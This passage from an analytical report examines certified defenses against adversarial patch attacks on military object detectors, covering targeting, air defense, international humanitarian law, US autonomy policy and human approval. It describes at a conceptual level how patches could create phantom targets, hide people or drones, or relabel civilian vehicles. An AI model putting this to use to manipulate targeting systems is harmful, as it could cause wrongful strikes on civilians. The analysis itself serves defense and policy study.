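
ObjectSeeker avoids alerts but needs far more computation. Breaking Defense's *'Success begets challenges'* quotes Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then NGA's director, as saying that detections and models had increased greatly while computing power had stayed at its 2017 level. The system was already starting to slow down. An agency in that position could probably run ObjectSeeker only on selected images.

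A guarantee against phantoms would directly protect analysts' review time, even if it didn't rule out every false box. A guarantee that exempts the patch's own location would still limit phantoms to a small area of each image, where an analyst could check them together. The exemption therefore does less harm when a person reviews the detections. Without such a guarantee, an operator who groups boxes by location should still check some of the repeated reports at random, so that an attacker can't hide a real vehicle among them.

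## When a detector helps choose targets, which guarantee matters more?

When a detection can lead directly to a strike, a guarantee against phantom objects matters more than one against hiding. The reverse is true when the system has to stop something that is already attacking. This assumes the detector is used only to find targets. If it is also used to find people, ambulances or protected emblems, hiding one of them can cause a wrongful strike, just as a phantom target can.

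### Striking something that isn't there

In surveillance, a phantom object mostly adds to review time. When the detector's boxes guide a weapon, its operators may fire at empty ground, which wastes a munition, can reveal the launch position and may kill people nearby. A strike can't be undone, whereas the detector may still find a missed vehicle in the next image.

Some attackers may want to cause such a strike. American forces depend on other countries' permission to use bases and airspace, and a strike that killed civilians in those countries could lose them that permission. In a letter to the defense secretary, US Senator Gallego (2026) warned that this gives adversaries a reason to manipulate hastily fielded weapons into causing friendly fire or civilian deaths. He cites no case of this happening.

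A guarantee against phantom objects that exempts the patch's own location is less useful for targeting than for surveillance, where an analyst only has to check a small area. An attacker could put the patch on the roof of a bus, and a false box confined to the patch would still direct the weapon at the bus.

A system can use size to filter out some phantoms of large targets. Suppose a detector guaranteed that at least half of any phantom box lies on the patch, which no published detector does. A sheet 2 m square could then produce a phantom of at most 8 square meters. A missile launcher 12 m long and 3 m wide covers 36 square meters, so a system that knows the camera's height could ignore every "launcher" box smaller than 20 square meters. A patch would then need to cover at least 10 square meters to produce a launcher that the system would accept. But the system would also ignore a real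 launcher mostly covered by trees, and the method doesn't work for people, who are smaller than the patch.

### Missing something that is about to strike

A launcher that the detector misses may fire first. The danger is greatest in air defense and self-protection, where the target is already approaching. A drone flying at 50 meters per second covers 2 km in 40 seconds. If a patch hides it until it is 500 meters away, the defenders have 10 seconds left. An attack that works only at a distance, as some of the stop-sign attacks did, could still use up most of the time to respond.

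ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes a U.S. memorandum of September 28, 2026, that directs commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using counter-drone systems. The memorandum speeds up approval of the equipment but doesn't change the rules for using it.

Phantoms still matter in air defense, even though an interceptor fired at empty sky may harm nobody. A battery with eight interceptors can fire at only eight objects, so an attacker could use phantoms to make it use up its interceptors before the real drones arrive.

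The published hiding guarantees are also weakest for distant drones, which air defense most needs to detect because they leave the most time to respond. A distant drone fills few pixels, and both DetectorGuard and ObjectSeeker certify small objects least often. When DetectorGuard raises an alert, a weapon looking for targets to strike can hold fire, but an air defense system that does so may let the drone through. The alert helps air defense only if radar or a person can take over in the seconds that remain.

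### Objects that should stop a strike

Suppose a system recommends a strike only if the detector reports a target and reports no person or ambulance within a set safety distance. A patch can cause a wrongful strike by adding a false target or hiding a real person. It can also prevent a strike on a real target by hiding the target or adding a false person next to it. The table gives the main cases.

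| Real object | What the patch does | Possible consequence | Guarantee that could apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enemy launcher or incoming drone | Hides it | It strikes first | Hiding |
| None (empty ground) | Adds a "launcher" | A wasted weapon, or a strike on people nearby | Phantom, unless the box is on the patch |
| Person or ambulance near a target | Hides it | A strike that the system should have ruled out | Hiding |
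| None (ground beside a launcher) | Adds a "person" | The launcher survives | Phantom, unless the box is on the patch |
| Civilian truck | Relabels it as military | A strike on civilians | Hiding, if it includes the label and a civilian label stops the strike |

ObjectSeeker's loose standard is less of a problem for detecting people than for detecting targets. Its certificate ensures that a correctly labeled box covers some part of the object. If a person whose detection is certified stands entirely within the safety distance, part of the box falls within it too, so the system holds fire. An image-sized "person" box would also satisfy the certificate, and the system would then hold fire everywhere. It would be useless against real targets, but the oversized box wouldn't cause a wrongful strike.

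The low certified recall is a more serious limitation. Most objects in ObjectSeeker's tests had no guarantee against a patch placed on them, and people seen from a drone would usually be much smaller than those objects.

A detector that reports a civilian truck as a military one has detected a real object but given it the wrong label, so the truck is neither hidden nor a phantom. If ObjectSeeker has certified the truck as civilian, its output must include a "civilian truck" box, but an attacker can still add a "military truck" box on the same vehicle. The certificate therefore prevents a strike only if the system holds fire whenever an object has any civilian label. DetectorGuard can't support this rule because its guarantee doesn't cover labels.

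The rule also gives an army an easier way to protect its own vehicles. To hide a launcher, a patch has to suppress every box on it. If a civilian label is enough to stop a strike, the patch only needs to add one false box, and ObjectSeeker doesn't prevent that. Anyone who adopts the rule accepts more missed targets in return for fewer strikes on civilians.

Many detectors have no class for civilian trucks. A certificate then has no civilian label to preserve, and a "military truck" box on a civilian vehicle is a false positive. A phantom-object guarantee could rule out that box if the patch covered only a small part of the vehicle.

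### Legal duties before an attack

Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that also permits decoys, sets out the main duties. The United States has signed but not ratified it. Article 48 requires the parties to a conflict to distinguish civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and to direct their operations only against military objectives.

Under Article 52(2), an object is a military objective only if it meets two conditions. Its nature, location, purpose or use must make an effective contribution to military action, and destroying, capturing or neutralizing it must offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A guaranteed "truck" label doesn't establish either condition, and even an accurate "military truck" label may not establish what military advantage a strike would offer.

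The treaty resolves some doubts in favor of civilians. Under Article 50(1), anyone who doubts whether a person is a civilian must consider that person a civilian. Article 52(3) covers objects normally dedicated to civilian purposes, such as houses, schools and places of worship. If there is doubt about whether such an object is making an effective contribution to military action, the attacker must presume that it isn't.

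A patch attack can make the detector report a civilian truck as military with high confidence, because the attacker chose the pattern to raise the confidence score. An operator may reasonably check further when the score is low, but a high score doesn't rule out an attack. If ObjectSeeker gave the truck two conflicting labels, the operator would at least know that its status is in question.

Article 57 requires those who plan or decide upon an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the objectives are not civilians, civilian objects or things under special protection. They must cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the objective isn't a military one. These precautions are limited to what is feasible, as Queguiner explains in the Red Cross's law review. For operations at sea or in the air, Article 57(4) requires "all reasonable" precautions instead. According to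 the *Tallinn Manual*, a study of how international law applies to cyber operations, the rules in the section containing Article 57 still apply to any operation with effects on land, so the "feasible" standard would govern a drone strike on a truck.

These articles are mostly about false engagements. They create no duty to find every enemy vehicle, so a hidden launcher may lead to deaths without anyone having broken the law. But hidden civilians matter legally even when the target is lawful, because the expected harm to civilians must not be excessive compared with the military advantage, as the ICRC's legal casebook explains. An attacker who hasn't detected the people nearby can't make that comparison properly.

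None of the four articles mentions certified robustness or any other technical standard. One could argue that a certified defense becomes a feasible precaution once it is affordable and reduces wrongful strikes. The argument is strongest for defenses that keep people and ambulances visible to the detector. But ObjectSeeker certifies so few objects that an attacking force could hardly treat its output as verification.

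In 2021 the Red Cross also proposed new rules for weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention. It called on governments to ban those that target people and those whose effects people can't sufficiently understand, predict and explain. It proposed restricting the rest, for example to attacking only objects that are military by nature and to operating only where there are no civilians. A certificate would not replace any of these restrictions, although a phantom guarantee would make one part of a weapon's behavior more predictable.

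### American policy on autonomous weapons

The main American policy is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It defines an unintended engagement as the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target, including unacceptable collateral damage. A strike on a phantom launcher falls under this definition, and a strike that kills people hidden by a patch can too.

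The directive gives less attention to missed targets. Its definition of failure is broad enough to include them, since it covers any inability to perform as intended and lists spoofing and decoys among the causes. But it defines minimizing failures as reducing unintended engagements to acceptable levels while still meeting mission objectives. It also says this does not mean eliminating risk by never engaging targets, so developers can't solve the phantom-object problem by building a weapon that never fires.

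The directive requires developers to test weapons in realistic conditions against adaptive adversaries who use "realistic and practicable countermeasures". Weapons that use AI must be resilient to adversarial attacks and spoofing, which for an object detector should include adaptive patch attacks. The directive calls for "sufficient confidence" but doesn't require a mathematical proof.

The directive requires three senior officials to approve most autonomous weapons before formal development, and three to approve them again before fielding. Before development, the officials must verify that the design and the way troops will use it account for risks to non-targets. Some weapons are exempt from this review, including supervised systems that engage objects rather than people to defend bases and crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks. The exemption covers many of the cases in which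 missing a threat is especially dangerous, but the testing requirements still apply.

A detector can influence a strike without being part of a weapon. The directive excludes unarmed platforms and systems that aren't weapon systems, so it seems not to cover a surveillance drone or an analysis program that recommends targets to people. Gallego asked the defense secretary how the department would prevent friendly fire caused by weapons or by recommendations from such tools.

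The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update to the directive within 90 days, by September 3, 2026. No updated text seems to be public. The memorandum defines robustness as the ability to maintain a level of performance in varied circumstances, including outside intended operating conditions. This definition is broader than a certificate, which guarantees nothing outside its threat model, but it does not require proof. Congress is considering its own rules, and a Senate panel has approved some, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

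Human Rights Watch (2023) criticized the directive for failing to clarify ambiguities in the 2012 version. Both versions require designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". That wording leaves unclear whether a person must approve each target or only be able to stop an attack. Phantoms are much more dangerous in the second case.

A written requirement also doesn't guarantee that developers will follow it. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a survey of ten military AI projects by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress. Some of the projects were designed to identify targets automatically. Officials on six projects had identified risks in operational use. Four said that their project's requirements were not aligned with the department's principles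 for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment. The sample is small, and some of the projects were at an early stage.

### Past mistakes

The best-known errors by an automated targeting system happened in Iraq in 2003. On March 23, an American Patriot air defense battery shot down a British Tornado jet, killing both crew members. The system had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar. The battery also got no reply from the Tornado's identification system, which should have marked it as friendly. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide and lacked a full communications link to its headquarters. On April 2, another Patriot battery mistook an American F/A-18 for a ballistic missile and shot it down, killing the pilot.

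Patriot relies on radar, and no one was trying to deceive it in these cases, so a patch certificate would not have applied. The errors still resemble the relabeled truck, because real aircraft were mislabeled. The Tornado's missing reply also resembles a hidden ambulance, because the Patriot crew lacked the one signal that should have stopped them from firing.

In other cases, people have misread correct data. In 1988, the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's computers showed the airliner climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending toward them. A more robust detector would not have corrected that mistake. The decoys in Kosovo were deliberate deception, but the pilots who struck them were looking at physical objects.

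The causes of recent strikes are harder to establish. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes an American investigation into a strike on an elementary school beside a Revolutionary Guard naval base in the Iranian city of Minab. The strike killed an estimated 120 children. The report does not attribute it to AI. Possible explanations for such a strike include an outdated map, a misread image or a weapon that missed, and a patch certificate would address none of these.

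In Gaza and Lebanon, Israel used American technology to track targets. AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026) reports that civilian deaths rose sharply, which raised fears that the tools had contributed. The rise alone doesn't establish that a model misidentified anyone. Deaths could also have risen because commanders accepted more civilian deaths for each correctly identified target.

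### Approval by a person

A person who checks each target can filter out many phantoms. Where a detector reports a launcher, a person may see a colorful sheet, and a second sensor may show nothing there. Some targeting experts quoted by NDTV suggest automatic checks against public sources such as Google Maps, with people reviewing any anomalies. These checks could help with schools and other buildings, because a patch in the camera's view can't alter the map, but they would help little with vehicles, which move.

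Confirmation works less well when the patch is far away or looks like a real target to people too. Even a careful operator will make some mistakes. If an operator wrongly approves each phantom with probability b, the chance that at least one of n phantoms gets through is

1 − (1 − b)ⁿ.

With ten phantoms and b at 5%, the probability is 40%. If time pressure raises b to 30%, the probability is 97%. The calculation assumes that the operator judges each phantom independently, but ten copies of the same patch would probably succeed or fail together more often.

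If the communications link is lost, a system that attacks only after an operator approves will not attack, but one that attacks unless an operator stops it in time will. In the table, the operator accepts 5% of the phantoms and 90% of the real targets that the detector reports.

| Chance that the operator responds in time | Phantoms attacked if approval is necessary | Phantoms attacked unless stopped | Real targets attacked if approval is necessary | Real targets attacked unless stopped |
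|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5% | 5% | 90% | 90% |
| 50% | 2.5% | 52.5% | 45% | 95% |
| 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |

A guarantee against phantom objects is most valuable when the system attacks unless a person stops it, because losing the link to that person removes the only filter for phantoms. If the system needs approval to attack, a lost link prevents attacks on phantoms and real targets alike. Air defense is the most likely use for a system that attacks by default, because waiting for approval may let the threat through, so defenders there may need guarantees against both phantom and hiding attacks.

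American doctrine may be moving in this direction. According to NDTV, the targeting doctrine that the Pentagon revised in April 2026 describes a future shift from people initiating actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring." It also warns against relying too heavily on AI output without human oversight. A Pentagon official said that a human is always involved in critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. The doctrine may therefore describe future systems rather than current practice.

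An operator can't approve a target that the detector doesn't report. If the detector reports a real launcher with probability d and the operator approves it with probability a, the chance of an attack is d × a, which is at most d. If a hiding patch lowers d to 10%, even an operator who approves every real launcher reported will approve at most one launcher in ten. To find the others, someone has to search the whole image or use another sensor.

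An operator is more likely to notice a hidden ambulance if it is next to a reported target, because the operator has to look at that part of the image anyway and may see the ambulance even though it has no box. This works only if the operator has time to examine the surrounding scene and the display shows it, rather than a tight crop of each target.
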